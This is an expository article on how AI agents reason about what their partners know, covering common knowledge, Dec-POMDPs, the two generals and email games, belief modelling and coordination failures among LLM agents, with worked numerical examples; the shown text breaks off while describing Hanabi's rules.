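# Perspective-taking and information asymmetry in multi-agent AI systems

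## Private information, beliefs and common knowledge

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents (programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions) that work on a common task or train and check one another. The agents seldom have the same information. For example, one may have read a document while another has seen only a summary. Perspective-taking means working out what another agent can observe, knows or believes, as distinct from what one knows oneself. People do this whenever they explain something to a newcomer. For artificial agents, it is a research problem with roots in logic, game theory, the psychology of conversation and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

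Suppose that two coding agents are repairing a shop's billing program. The first reads in a file of pricing notes that the shop always rounds amounts down to the whole cent. It corrects the invoices and then writes to the second agent, "Round the refunds the same way." The instruction is clear to anyone who has read the notes, but the second agent has not. It rounds to the nearest cent by default, and nothing in the message rules that out, so the refunds stop matching the invoices.

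Current products separate agents in this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its documentation that each subagent (a helper to which a main agent hands part of a job) runs in its own fresh conversation and returns only its final message. IBM describes a similar default for its coding assistant, whose subagents receive no files or tool results unless the main agent passes them on. This separation lets a subagent read dozens of files without filling up the main agent's conversation, but it also means the main agent has not seen those files. *AECP* (2026), a paper on a communication protocol for coding agents, describes both delegation and teams in which agents coordinate among themselves.

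### What an agent believes about its partner

The rounding rule is the first agent's private information because that agent has observed it and the other has not. Information can be private without anyone hiding it. An information asymmetry is any situation in which agents hold different private information. Usually each agent knows something the other does not. Here, the second agent may have read refund code that the first has not.

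In formal models, a belief is a probability distribution over what an agent cannot observe. For example, the first agent might assign a probability of 0.9 to its partner having read the notes. For a language model, the word is used more loosely to mean a claim that the model relies on consistently across contexts. Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write $K_i\varphi$ for "agent $i$ knows $\varphi$" and require that $K_i\varphi$ imply $\varphi$.

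The first agent made an egocentric assumption by treating its own information as if the other agent shared it. It may have done this without forming any explicit belief about its partner. The term comes from psychology, where "egocentric bias" means a tendency to assume that others automatically share one's own perspective. *Human thinking, shared intentionality, and egocentric biases* describes an experiment by Savitsky and colleagues in which a director tells a listener to "move the mouse". Both can see a computer mouse, but only the listener can see a toy mouse, and the listener knows this. Listeners reached for objects that only they could see, and did so more often when the director was a friend than a stranger.

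People can make such errors even when they know what others see. According to *Perspective-taking across cultures*, healthy adults work this out easily but then fail to use it when they interpret what a partner says. Asking the first coding agent whether its partner has read the notes would therefore test only whether it can work out what its partner knows. The message it writes would show whether it uses that knowledge. People often adjust their messages to what they think the listener knows. In an example from *Spontaneous perspective-taking in real-time language comprehension*, a speaker says "my son-in-law, Charlie" instead of "Charlie" when she assumes that the listener needs the extra words.

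An agent can make the egocentric assumption that others share its interpretations as well as its knowledge. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in traces, the records of runs by agents built on large language models (LLMs). Of 456 traces with a failure of communication or deliberation, 98 involved agents with different interpretations of the task, its terms or the answer they were looking for. In only 29 traces, one part of the system held relevant information but did not pass it on clearly. This difference may be partly because an unmentioned fact is harder to detect in a trace than an argument in which agents misunderstand each other.

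"What does my partner know?" is a first-order question about another agent, and "What does my partner think I know?" is a second-order one. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, by Clark and Marshall, shows that even a plain noun phrase can depend on the second. In their example, Ann and Bob read in the early edition of a newspaper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, and Ann sees the correction but Bob does not. When Ann asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will think of the wrong film, for the same reason that the second coding agent picked the wrong rounding rule.

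In another version, Bob has also seen the correction and has circled it in red. Ann finds the circle, so she knows that he knows. But Bob cannot tell that she has seen the late edition, so he will probably misunderstand her question and think she means the film he supposes she still expects. The coding agents could make the same mistake. If the second agent had read the pricing notes but believed that the first had not, it would most naturally take "the same way" to mean ordinary rounding.

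### Distributed, mutual and common knowledge

Clark and Marshall take their scenarios up to five levels of "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows", and give a method for building a scenario with one more level each time. No finite number of levels is enough. To describe what is missing, Halpern and Moses define several states of knowledge for a group $G$.

Distributed knowledge is the weakest form of group knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact when someone who knew everything its members know would also know that fact. If the first coding agent knows that refunds round down, and the second knows that a certain refund comes to 4.508 euros, the pair has distributed knowledge that the customer should get 4.50 euros, although neither agent knows it.

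Mutual knowledge requires that every member know the fact, which Halpern and Moses write as $E_G\varphi$. It implies nothing about what the members know of one another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think that she alone knows it. One student says it aloud, and from then on each knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows, without end. The fact has become common knowledge:

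$$C_G\varphi \;\equiv\; E_G\varphi \wedge E_G^2\varphi \wedge E_G^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Here $E_G^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$, and so on up. (Clark and Marshall, following the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, use "mutual knowledge" for this unending kind. In what follows it has only the weaker sense.)

The muddy-children puzzle shows that the difference has practical consequences, even though everyone already has the fact in both cases. Alice and Bob have been playing and both have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other's forehead but not their own. Their father repeatedly asks whether either of them can prove that they are muddy, and they answer truthfully and simultaneously. Let $m$ be the fact that at least one child is muddy.

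Both children know $m$ from the start because each sees a muddy face. But Alice does not know whether she is muddy. If she were clean, Bob would see no mud and would not know $m$. So Alice does not know that Bob knows $m$, and $E^2m$ is false even though $m$ is mutual knowledge. She learns nothing when Bob answers "no", because he would say "no" whether her face was muddy or clean, and this remains true however many times the father asks.

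Now suppose he first announces that at least one of them is muddy. Both children again answer "no" to his first question, but this time Alice can learn from Bob's answer. If her face were clean, Bob would have seen that, concluded from the announcement that he was muddy, and said "yes". Because he said "no", she knows she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say "yes" to the second question.

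When two children are muddy, each child already knows $m$, that at least one of them is muddy, before the father announces it. His announcement adds $E^2m$, meaning that everyone knows that everyone knows $m$. It also makes $m$ common knowledge, provided it is common knowledge that the children take in whatever he announces publicly. Halpern and Moses point out that telling each child the same thing privately would not have helped. With $k$ muddy children, the group needs $E^km$ but has only $E^{k-1}m$ before the announcement.

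Sending the pricing notes to each coding agent privately differs in the same way from putting them where every agent reads them and knows that the others do. Halpern and Moses note that distributed, mutual and common knowledge coincide when processors share one memory and their knowledge is based on its contents, but are distinct when each processor has its own memory and they exchange messages. They also adopt from Clark and Marshall two ways that common knowledge ordinarily arises. One is membership of a community, such as licensed drivers, who all know what a red light means. The other is presence together at the event, as when the father speaks to both children at once. Designers can imitate membership by building a fact into every agent before the system starts. Presence is harder to imitate with messages, and Halpern and Moses prove that it is impossible over a channel that may lose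 them.

### The Dec-POMDP

Reinforcement learning has a standard model for agents that want the same thing and see different things: the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it as an extension of the single-agent case. In notation close to that of Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, it has these parts:

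- A set of states $\mathcal{S}$. A state $s$ is the full situation; for the coding agents, the whole code base and the pricing notes.
- A set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$. The joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ and the current state fix the probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of each next state.
- An observation function $Z_i$ for each agent, which gives the probability that agent $i$ observes $o^i$ in state $s$.
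- An action-observation history for each agent, $\tau^i_t=(o^i_0,a^i_0,\dots,a^i_{t-1},o^i_t)$: everything that agent $i$ has seen and done up to time $t$.
- A local policy $\pi_i(a^i\mid\tau^i_t)$ for each agent, which turns its own history into probabilities over its own actions.
- One reward function $R(s,a)$, whose value counts for all the agents alike.

The agents' common aim is to maximise the expected return

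$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t R_t\Big],$$

where $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ is the joint policy, $H$ the last time step and $\gamma$ a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The information asymmetry sits in the local policies. Agent $i$'s action can depend on $\tau^i$ and on nothing else, while the reward depends on what everybody does. An agent therefore has to form beliefs, which it revises with each observation, about its partners' histories as well as about the state.

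This difficulty remains even when the agents have identical goals and a single planner writes all their policies in advance. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon problem with two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. In the worst case, an exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time, whereas exponential time is enough for one agent with partial information.

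Their proof uses a tiling game that shows why planning is hard. The environment picks two positions on a large grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own position, and both lose if the two tiles could not belong to one consistent pattern. Because neither agent sees the other's position, they can be sure of never losing only if their policies contain the same complete pattern. Bernstein and colleagues also consider the special case in which all the observations taken together determine the state, so the agents have distributed knowledge of it. With three or more agents, planning is just as hard in this case if the agents don't actually pool their observations.

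Agents that plan separately can also fail when the plans are easy to find. Hayler and colleagues test language models on a game called Cat and Dog, in which a signaller sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog and a guesser tries to name it. A correct guess gains both players 10 points, and a wrong one loses them both 10. The signaller can turn on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the guesser sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small sure reward. The players earn the full 10 points if they both take "light on" to mean cat, or both take it to mean dog. Either meaning is a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works only if both players follow it. Without an agreement, the light is useless because a guess that is right half the time averages zero points, and the best plan is to remove the wall and keep 5.

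In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, the signaller, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then settled on "on means cat" as the usual one. GPT-5.2, the guesser, took "on means dog" to be the natural convention. Both were trying to maximise the same score, but each assumed that the other shared its reading of the light. This is a clear case of the egocentric assumption, because neither reading was inherently correct.

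### Self-play and cross-play

Whether such a mismatch appears depends on which agents play together. In self-play, an agent learns or plays with a copy of itself or with its training partner. Training seeks the pair of policies with the highest $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ and adjusts both together, so any convention that one policy adopts is available to the other. Self-play has worked well in games of pure conflict, and *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) credits it with superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In cooperative games, it often produces arbitrary conventions that "only work among agents trained together" (*Expected Return Symmetries*, 2025).

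Cross-play pairs agents that different people or different training runs have developed independently. For agents $i$ and $j$ in a two-player game, Hayler and colleagues average over both ways of assigning the roles:

$$J(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)+J(\pi_j^1,\pi_i^2)\big],$$

where $\pi_i^1$ is agent $i$'s policy in the first role.

Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers, without communicating, and earn a point if they choose the same one. A pair trained together by self-play can settle on any lever and score 1 every time. Two strangers can do no better than choose at random, for an expected score of 0.1. When Hu and colleagues trained agents by self-play on a slight variant of this game, the agents earned the full point with their training partners but entirely failed to coordinate with agents from other training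 runs. A high self-play score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will coordinate with a stranger, as when self-driving cars from several manufacturers meet on the same road, the example Hu and colleagues give.

### Peers, teachers and supervisors

The agents discussed so far are peers, which have equal standing and act side by side. Each has private information and must rely on what the other reports. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of pairs of coding agents, puts the partners in separate workspaces. When one claims to have added code at line 50, the other has to trust the claim because it is working on a different branch of the program and cannot check.

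Designers often deliberately give a teacher model privileged information, meaning information that it has during training but the student model will not have when it acts. (Psychologists of language use "privileged" more broadly, for anything only one party to a conversation knows.) For example, a teacher that can see the whole map turns left to avoid an obstacle around the corner. The student sees only the corridor, so it learns to turn left in corridors whether or not there is an obstacle.

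A supervisor rules on another model's work. It may be a judge, whose verdicts serve as a score or a training reward, or a reviewer, which decides whether to accept code. The supervised model knows how it produced its answer, but the supervisor may see little of that process. The supervisor may have a reference answer or test result that the supervised model lacks, and this information matters a good deal. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which follows coding agents through chains of twenty requests, finds that agents asked to review code can barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code. A single "that's wrong" from outside recovered part of what the agents had lost to earlier mistakes, but a fresh start without that information did not.

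## How assuming shared information breaks coordination

In Cat and Dog, a game where a lamp has no agreed meaning, a player can calculate how sure it needs to be of its partner. Hayler and colleagues name the players Alice, who sees the animal, and Bob, who guesses what it is. A correct guess gains the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Using the lamp doesn't reduce their score, while removing the wall guarantees them a total of 5. Alice can also end the game immediately for 1 point.

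Let $p$ be the probability that Bob reads the lamp as Alice means it. If Bob always guesses, signalling is worth on average

$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10.$$

This beats the 5 points for removing the wall only when $p$ exceeds 0.75. An agent that assumes its own convention is obvious in effect sets $p$ to 1, so it expects 10 points and sees no reason to remove the wall. If only 60% of its possible partners share its reading, signalling earns 2 points on average, 3 fewer than removing the wall, even though its convention is the most popular one.

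Bob can also end the game instead of guessing, for half a point, so he should guess only if he is more than 52.5% sure what the lamp means. If both readings seem equally likely to him, he should stop. Signalling then earns half a point, which is less than Alice would have got by ending the game herself.

Alice cannot work out $p$ by studying the lamp, because $p$ depends on Bob. If Bob is her training partner, $p$ may be 1, and her egocentric assumption does no harm. If he is a stranger, she has no evidence for either reading, so $p$ is 0.5 and she should remove the wall. Several language models use the lamp anyway, but a suitable training method can lead agents to remove the wall.

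Alice could avoid the problem by telling Bob beforehand what the lamp will mean. One message is enough if it is certain to arrive and both players know that. If messages sometimes get lost, she can't be sure Bob received hers, and he can't be sure she will rely on it.

### The two generals problem

Two divisions of an army are camped on opposite sides of a valley held by the enemy. Only the northern general knows whether the enemy is prepared. An attack succeeds if the enemy is unprepared and both divisions attack at dawn, and fails otherwise. The generals can communicate only by messengers, who may never arrive. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) sets three conditions for a successful plan: neither division attacks a prepared enemy, neither attacks alone, and the two sometimes attack together.

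Suppose the northern general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends the message "attack". When it arrives, the southern general knows that the enemy is unprepared, but the northern general does not know that he knows. He sends a confirmation. When that arrives, she knows that he knows, but he does not know that she does, so she confirms the confirmation. With $\varphi$ for "the enemy is unprepared", and $N$ and $S$ for the two generals, the messages that arrive establish

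$$K_S\varphi,\qquad K_NK_S\varphi,\qquad K_SK_NK_S\varphi,\;\dots$$

Each delivery adds one level. Common knowledge requires every level, so no finite number of confirmations produces it.

The generals cannot solve the problem by agreeing to attack after ten confirmations. Suppose that some plan meets all three conditions, and take the shortest exchange of delivered messages after which both generals attack. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so that general attacks either way. The receiver must therefore attack even if the message is lost, because otherwise the sender would sometimes attack alone. Both generals would then attack after an exchange that is one message shorter, which contradicts the choice of the shortest. The shortest exchange also cannot be empty, because the southern general would then attack without knowing whether the enemy is prepared.

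The proof depends on the word "ever". Morris and Shin point out that someone who cares about average results can accept a small risk of a lone attack. Suppose that the enemy is prepared with probability 0.1 and that each messenger fails to arrive with probability 0.01. A successful attack is worth 1 to the army, a failed one costs it 10, and staying put is worth 0. Under the best plan, the northern general attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the southern general attacks if he has received at least one message. The army's average payoff is

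$$0.9\times(0.99\times 1-0.01\times 10)=0.801,$$

compared with 0.9 if every messenger got through. The northern division attacks alone in fewer than 1% of cases.

Morris and Shin conclude that coordination is fairly easy for agents that reliably follow their instructions, as computer processors usually do. They add that designers of computer protocols often want a guaranteed minimum of performance instead of a good average, and this plan does not guarantee a minimum.

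### The electronic mail game

The plan becomes unstable when each general decides independently. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) describes two players who face one of two possible coordination games, but only one player is told which. He shows that their situation can differ greatly from common knowledge even when a large but finite number of statements of the form "I know that you know that I know" are true.

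Morris and Shin retell this game with the two generals. A general who holds back now gets 0, whatever the other does. One who attacks gets 1 if the attack succeeds and $-10$ if it fails (Morris and Shin leave the size of this loss open and require only that it be large). When the enemy is unprepared, the payoffs are as follows, with the northern general's first:

| | South attacks | South holds |
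|---|---|---|
| **North attacks** | 1, 1 | −10, 0 |
| **North holds** | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

If a general thinks the other will attack with probability $q$, attacking is worth $q-10(1-q)$, which is positive only when $q$ exceeds $10/11$, or about 0.91. If it were common knowledge that the enemy was unprepared, both generals could attack, each expecting the other to do so.

Instead, they exchange messages. The northern general sends one if the enemy is unprepared, and each general confirms every message received until one fails to arrive. Each knows only how many messages he or she has sent and received. The argument then runs in steps:

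1. If the northern general knows that the enemy is prepared, she holds, because no attack can succeed.
2. Suppose the southern general has received nothing. Either the enemy is prepared, which has probability 0.1, or the enemy is unprepared and the first message did not arrive, which has probability $0.9\times0.01=0.009$. He therefore puts the chance of a prepared enemy at $0.1/0.109$, or about 0.92. Even if the northern general would attack an unprepared enemy, attacking would cost him about 9 points on average, so he holds.
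3. Suppose the northern general has sent one message and has received no confirmation. Either her message went missing, with probability 0.009, or his confirmation did, with probability $0.9\times0.99\times0.01=0.00891$. The chance that hers went missing is thus slightly over one half (0.5025). In that case he holds, by step 2. Attacking would cost her about 4.5 points on average even if he attacked in the other case, so she holds.
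4. Suppose the southern general has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more. Either his confirmation went missing or her reply to it did, and the chance that it was his is again 0.5025. In that case she holds, by step 3, so he holds too.
5. Every later step repeats this calculation. The general who is waiting for a reply thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other is one step behind, where the previous step has already ruled out an attack.

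The generals therefore never attack, even after a thousand messages have arrived. A more reliable messenger service does not help, because if a messenger fails to arrive with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the chance in steps 3 to 5 is $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, which is always above one half. A general who trusted her messenger 99 times in 100 now doubts him so much because she has not received a reply. She knows that either her message or the reply went missing, and the two are almost equally likely.

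Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that this result also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, rejects the assumption that the agents have common knowledge that they are rational, and attributes to it their failure to coordinate in these models even where coordinating would be rational. The induction does need something like this assumption, because at the hundredth step a general relies on the other having worked through the ninety-ninth, which in turn relies on the ninety-eighth. If she suspects that he stopped reasoning after the first few steps, she may reasonably expect him to attack, and attacking may then be her best choice too.

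The generals' separate payoffs also matter. Agents in a Dec-POMDP share one reward, so both lose 10 points if only one attacks. Suppose the northern general has received no confirmation but expects the southern general to attack if he got her message. She should attack, because attacking yields $-4.5$ points on average, while holding yields about $-5.0$ because he may be attacking without her. A shared reward thus makes the good plan stable, provided each agent expects the other to follow it. But if she expects him to hold after a single message, she should hold as well. Agents that plan separately can still end up never attacking, even though they have the same goal.

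### Common p-belief

An essay on the Alignment Forum, *Contra Common Knowledge*, argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, although people often use it to explain how they coordinate. Even if that is right, coordination can succeed with something weaker. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with sufficiently strong belief. A fact is common $p$-belief when every agent believes it with probability at least $p$, believes with probability at least $p$ that every agent does so, and so on without end.

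Nobody can check an endless list, but Monderer and Samet found an equivalent test that takes one step. An event is $p$-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least $p$. A fact is common $p$-belief if some $p$-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least $p$.

The generals pass this test if the northern general sends a single message and the southern general does not reply. When the enemy is unprepared and the message arrives, the southern general is certain of both facts. The northern general knows the enemy is unprepared and is 99% sure the message arrived, so she gives the combined event a probability of 0.99. The event is therefore 0.99-evident, and whenever it occurs, it is common 0.99-belief that the enemy is unprepared. Attacking requires only that a general be more than about 91% sure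 the other will attack, so both can attack even though each considers only his or her own payoff. The northern general's attack is worth 0.89 points on average, and the southern general is sure to win if he has the message.

Confirmations gave the generals more information and made them unable to coordinate. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, notes that better information can reduce common $p$-belief. Suppose that a hundred messages have arrived in the electronic mail game. A hundred levels of "she knows that he knows" are certain, but at the next level, the general who sent the hundredth message believes there is less than a one-half chance that it arrived. With a single message, the northern general is never certain that the southern general knows anything, but belief at every level is at least 0.99. A long chain of knowledge helps little if the belief at its end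 is weak, because the induction starts there and works back.

Agents can hold strong beliefs about each other's beliefs at every level and still lack common $p$-belief. Morris calls a fact iterated $p$-belief when player 1 believes it with probability at least $p$, believes that player 2 does, believes that player 2 believes that player 1 does, and so on, with the same holding for player 2. Common $p$-belief also requires the players to believe, with probability at least $p$, that such claims are true together. In one of his examples, player 2 cannot tell apart three equally likely situations. Player 1 believes the fact in two of them and believes that player 2 believes it in two of them, but both claims hold in only one. Player 2 therefore gives each claim a probability of 2/3, but gives the two together a probability of only 1/3.

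Such a gap can prevent coordination. In another of Morris's examples, two players get 9 points each for taking a risky action together, and a player who takes it alone loses 10, so each needs to be only 10/19 (about 53%) sure that the other will take it too. In almost all cases, it is iterated $p$-belief that these are the payoffs, with $p$ as close to 1 as one likes, yet nobody ever takes the risk. A gap this wide may be rare in practice, because Morris's construction uses about $5\times10^{13213}$ possible situations to get iterated belief at 0.999 without common belief at even 0.501. However, he proves only that at least nine are necessary.

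Monderer and Samet's result partly resolves the problem raised by the electronic mail game. As Morris and Shin summarise it, if players with finitely many actions can coordinate when the game is common knowledge, they can nearly always coordinate when it is common $p$-belief, for some $p$ close enough to 1. For self-interested players, such belief is also necessary. A designer can sometimes produce it easily. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that two players can coordinate if a mediator informs both about the game in the same way and messages rarely fail. With the generals' payoffs and a separate messenger for each general, the failure rate must be below one in eleven. A main agent that sends the same notice to two subagents is in a similar position to this mediator, provided each subagent knows that the other is also a recipient.

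Coordinating on a convention is harder when there are many to choose from. Morris and Shin consider agents who each pick a point on a continuous scale and want to be close to the others, where the best point for everyone depends on circumstances. If the circumstances are common knowledge, the agents can always choose the best point. If they are only common $p$-belief, however close $p$ is to 1, the agents' only stable option is to choose the same point every time, whatever the circumstances.

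### When agents underestimate what their partners know

Agents can also underestimate what their partners know. Suppose Alice and Bob have both read in the rules of Cat and Dog that "light on" means cat, but each thinks the other skipped that page. Alice sets $p$ to 0.5 and removes the wall. They get 5 points instead of a possible 10. This mistake does less harm than the opposite one, because removing the wall works whatever Bob knows.

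When there is no such safe option, both agents may try to make up for a gap that does not exist. Suppose one agent prepares a shop's price list and another prints invoices from it. Both have read a note that the supplier's prices leave out a 20% sales tax, but each believes that only it has read the note. The first agent adds the tax to the list because it expects the printing agent to forget it. The printing agent adds the tax again because it assumes that the list leaves it out. The customer pays 144 euros for an item that should cost 120. Both agents had the right information about the tax, and each would have produced a correct invoice with a partner that had not read the note.

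Telling each agent that the other has read the note would not be enough to fix this. Each might then leave the tax to the other, and the customer would pay 100 euros. They also need a convention for which one adds the tax.

Underestimating others can also stop a group from acting at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which four people, Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, are each willing to join a revolt if at least three of them take part. They are connected in a square, in that order, and each knows only whether their two neighbours are willing. Ada knows that she, Ben and Dan are willing, which is enough for a revolt, but she doesn't know whether Cleo is. If Cleo were unwilling, Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Ada, and would stay at home. Ada cannot rule this out, so she stays at home too. The others reason the same way, so nobody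 revolts, although everyone is willing.

If Ada were connected to Cleo instead of Dan, then Ada, Ben and Cleo would all know about one another and know that they did. Their willingness to revolt would be common knowledge among the three, even though nobody had announced it publicly, so they would revolt. Dan, who would know only about Cleo, would stay at home.

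## How learning agents infer what their partners know

An agent can often work out what its partner knows by watching what the partner does. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) gives the example of a driver who comes up behind a line of stopped cars. She cannot see the road in front of them, but she can infer that a pedestrian is crossing, because the other drivers can see the road and have stopped. She is assuming that they stop for pedestrians and seldom for anything else, so she will be wrong if they have stopped to look at an accident.

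### Updating a belief from a partner's actions

Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems*, build agents that make this kind of inference with Bayes' rule. Let $\omega$ be something that partner $j$ may know and agent $i$ cannot see. When $j$ takes action $a_j$ in situation $s$, agent $i$ changes its belief from $b_i$ to $b_i'$:

$$b_i'(\omega)\;\propto\;\hat\pi_j(a_j\mid s,\omega)\;b_i(\omega).$$

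Here $\hat\pi_j$, the policy that $i$ assumes $j$ follows, gives the probability that $j$ would take this action if $\omega$ were the case. The sign $\propto$ means that $i$ then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that the first coding agent in the billing example wants to know whether its partner has read the pricing notes, which tell agents to round down. It starts with a belief of 0.5. It assumes that an agent that has read the notes writes code that rounds down 90% of the time, and that an agent that has not read them does so 20% of the time. It then sees its partner write a function that rounds down. Its new belief that the partner has read the notes is

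$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}\approx0.82.$$

Now suppose the assumed policy is wrong. The partner has not read the notes, but it rounds down 90% of the time either way. Its code gives no information about whether it has read them, so the belief should stay at 0.5. The first agent still arrives at 0.82 because it does the same calculation.

More evidence makes this error worse. Each function that rounds down multiplies the first agent's odds that its partner has read the notes by 4.5, and each one that does not divides them by 8. After ten functions, nine of which round down, the odds are about 95,000 to 1. The agent started at even odds but now makes the egocentric assumption that its partner knows the rule. It will therefore leave the rule out of its messages to a partner that has never seen it.

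An agent can protect itself by treating its partner's policy as uncertain too. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes type-based reasoning, in which an agent considers several possible types of partner and favours those that best predicted the observed actions. Suppose the first agent gives equal weight to a careful type, which behaves as it originally assumed, and a habitual type, which rounds down 90% of the time whatever it has read. After the same ten functions, its belief that the partner has read the notes is about two thirds, because the evidence has ruled out only a careful partner that has not read them. The agent therefore still has good reason to spell out the rule.

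The agent could also look for better evidence by asking its partner to write code for another shop, where the notes do not apply. A careful partner would usually round to the nearest cent, while a habitual one would still round down. Albrecht and Stone warn that such exploratory actions can influence the other agent in unintended ways. They also note that type-based reasoning can find the right type after only a few observations, provided the true type, or a similar one, is among those considered. An agent that had not considered the habitual type would be back at odds of 95,000 to 1. Off-belief learning avoids relying on the partner's habits by fixing in advance the policy that agents assume when they interpret one another's actions.

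### Beliefs about beliefs

The partner may also be making inferences, which the update above does not account for. Its actions then depend on what it believes about the first agent. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, which represents these beliefs from one agent's viewpoint. Unlike agents in a Dec-POMDP, agents in an I-POMDP may have different goals.

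In the version for two agents that Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) set out in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, agent $i$ has beliefs over a set of interactive states:

$$IS_{i,0}=S,\qquad IS_{i,l}=S\times M_{j,l-1}\quad(l\ge1).$$

$S$ is the set of physical states, and $M_{j,l-1}$ is a set of models of the other agent. Each model includes $j$'s belief, which is nested one level less deeply than $i$'s. At level 0, the first coding agent has beliefs only about the code and the notes. At level 1, it also has beliefs about what its partner believes about them. At level 2, it has beliefs about what its partner thinks the first agent believes.

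This nesting can in principle continue forever, and no computer can process infinitely many levels. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define finitely nested I-POMDPs, which stop at a chosen level, as computable approximations. Even a few levels require a lot of computation. If an agent represents each uncertain quantity by ten samples, it needs ten states for a belief about the world, ten sets of ten for a belief about its partner's belief, and a thousand states for the next level. With more partners, each level also multiplies the work by the number of other agents.

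Cutting off the recursion saves time and can also change what agents do. In the electronic mail game, two generals who reason through every level never attack. Suppose the southern general does not model the northern general and attacks as soon as he knows that the enemy is unprepared. If the northern general models him correctly, she can attack once his first confirmation arrives. A southern general who models her in turn can attack once he has her second message. Each extra level requires one more delivered message. However, the gain depends on guessing correctly where the other general stops reasoning. If she assumes that he does not model her, but he in fact reasons through every level, she attacks alone.

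Simplifying the model of the other agent also saves time. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's actions as if that agent could see the full state of the world, which reduces planning to polynomial time. The theoretical justification holds when the agents have fine sensing and precise control of their actions. For two coding agents with different files, this shortcut would mean assuming that the partner has read everything.

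In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) train neural networks to approximate nested beliefs instead of calculating them exactly. During training, each agent can see the other agents' histories after the fact, as card players might look back at everyone's hands. It runs its own network on another agent's history to find out what it would have believed in that agent's position. It then learns to predict that belief from its own history.

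A small game shows what such a network must capture. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The first player can open a door or listen. Each time she listens, the tiger has an even chance of growling, which tells her where it is. A second player, farther away, can hear whether the tiger growls but not from which side. He must guess whether she will open a door or listen again. To do so, he needs to know whether she knows where the tiger is, even though he does not know himself.

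If an agent's network represents its partner's belief by a single sample, the agent cannot tell whether the partner is certain or has no idea, because the sample is "left" half the time and "right" half the time in either case. Ten samples reveal the difference. They all agree if the partner has heard a growl, but if it has not, the chance that all ten are "left" is only 1 in 1,024. Moreno and colleagues found that agents trained with ten samples solved the game and that agents trained with one failed badly.

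Moreno and colleagues also tested a competitive game in which two players gather rocks, papers and scissors before they meet. Agents with a learned belief about the opponent's hidden collection earned more than agents without one, and agents that also modelled the opponent's belief earned still more. The advantage from modelling the opponent's belief disappeared when the networks used one sample instead of ten. The researchers made the learning easier by specifying in advance which facts mattered, in this case the numbers of rocks, papers and scissors.

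These agents can represent a partner as certain of something they do not know themselves, so they do learn the partner's view in a substantial sense. But they calculate that view by running their own network on the partner's observations, so the method corrects for differences in what agents have seen but not in how they interpret it. In Cat and Dog, where two models interpreted the same lamp in opposite ways, knowing that the partner had seen the lamp would not have helped.

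### Hanabi and public beliefs

Researchers often study beliefs about beliefs with Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players in which everyone sees all the hands except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

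- Give a hint, by choosing a colour or a rank and pointing out all the cards of that kind in another player's hand. This uses up one of the group's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card, without necessarily knowing what it is. If it does not fit on a stack, the group loses one of its three lives.

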